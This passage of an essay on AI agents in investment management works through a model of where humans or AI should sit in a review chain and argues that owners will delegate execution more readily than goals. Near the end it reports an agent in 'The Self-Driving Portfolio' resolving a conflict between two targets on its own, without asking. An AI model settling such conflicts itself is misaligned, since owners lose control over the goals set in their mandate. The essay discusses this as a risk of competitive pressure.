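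Hadfield and Koh describe a model that helps show what such an owner would give up by leaving final decisions to people. Each reviewer in a chain corrects some errors and introduces others, and the reviewer with the highest ratio of correction rate to new-error rate should go last. Suppose one decision in five starts out wrong. A person corrects 40% of errors and spoils 2% of good decisions, a ratio of 20, while an AI agent corrects 60% and spoils 6%, a ratio of 10. The final error rate is 9.4% with the person last and 10.6% with the agent last.

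If the agent improves and spoils only 2%, its ratio rises to 30 and it should go last. Then 7.2% of decisions end up wrong, compared with 7.6% if the person still goes last. Some owners could accept the extra 0.4 percentage points of wrong decisions in this example, and others could not. In a fact-checking experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite, leaving the whole task to AI worked better than combining AI with people.

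Both cases involve questions with a right answer. The choice between holding 60% and 75% in shares depends instead on who would have to cover a loss, so being better at spotting errors gives an agent no special claim to make it. Competition therefore gives owners a strong reason to delegate execution but a much weaker one to delegate the goal.

People could still lose control of the goal through gaps in the mandate. When two targets conflicted, the chief investment officer agent in *The Self-Driving Portfolio* resolved the conflict itself. The pension fund's trial mandate requires its agent to stop and ask when instructions conflict. But a rival whose agent guesses will trade sooner, so a fund under pressure would probably drop that requirement long before it let an agent decide whom to pay.
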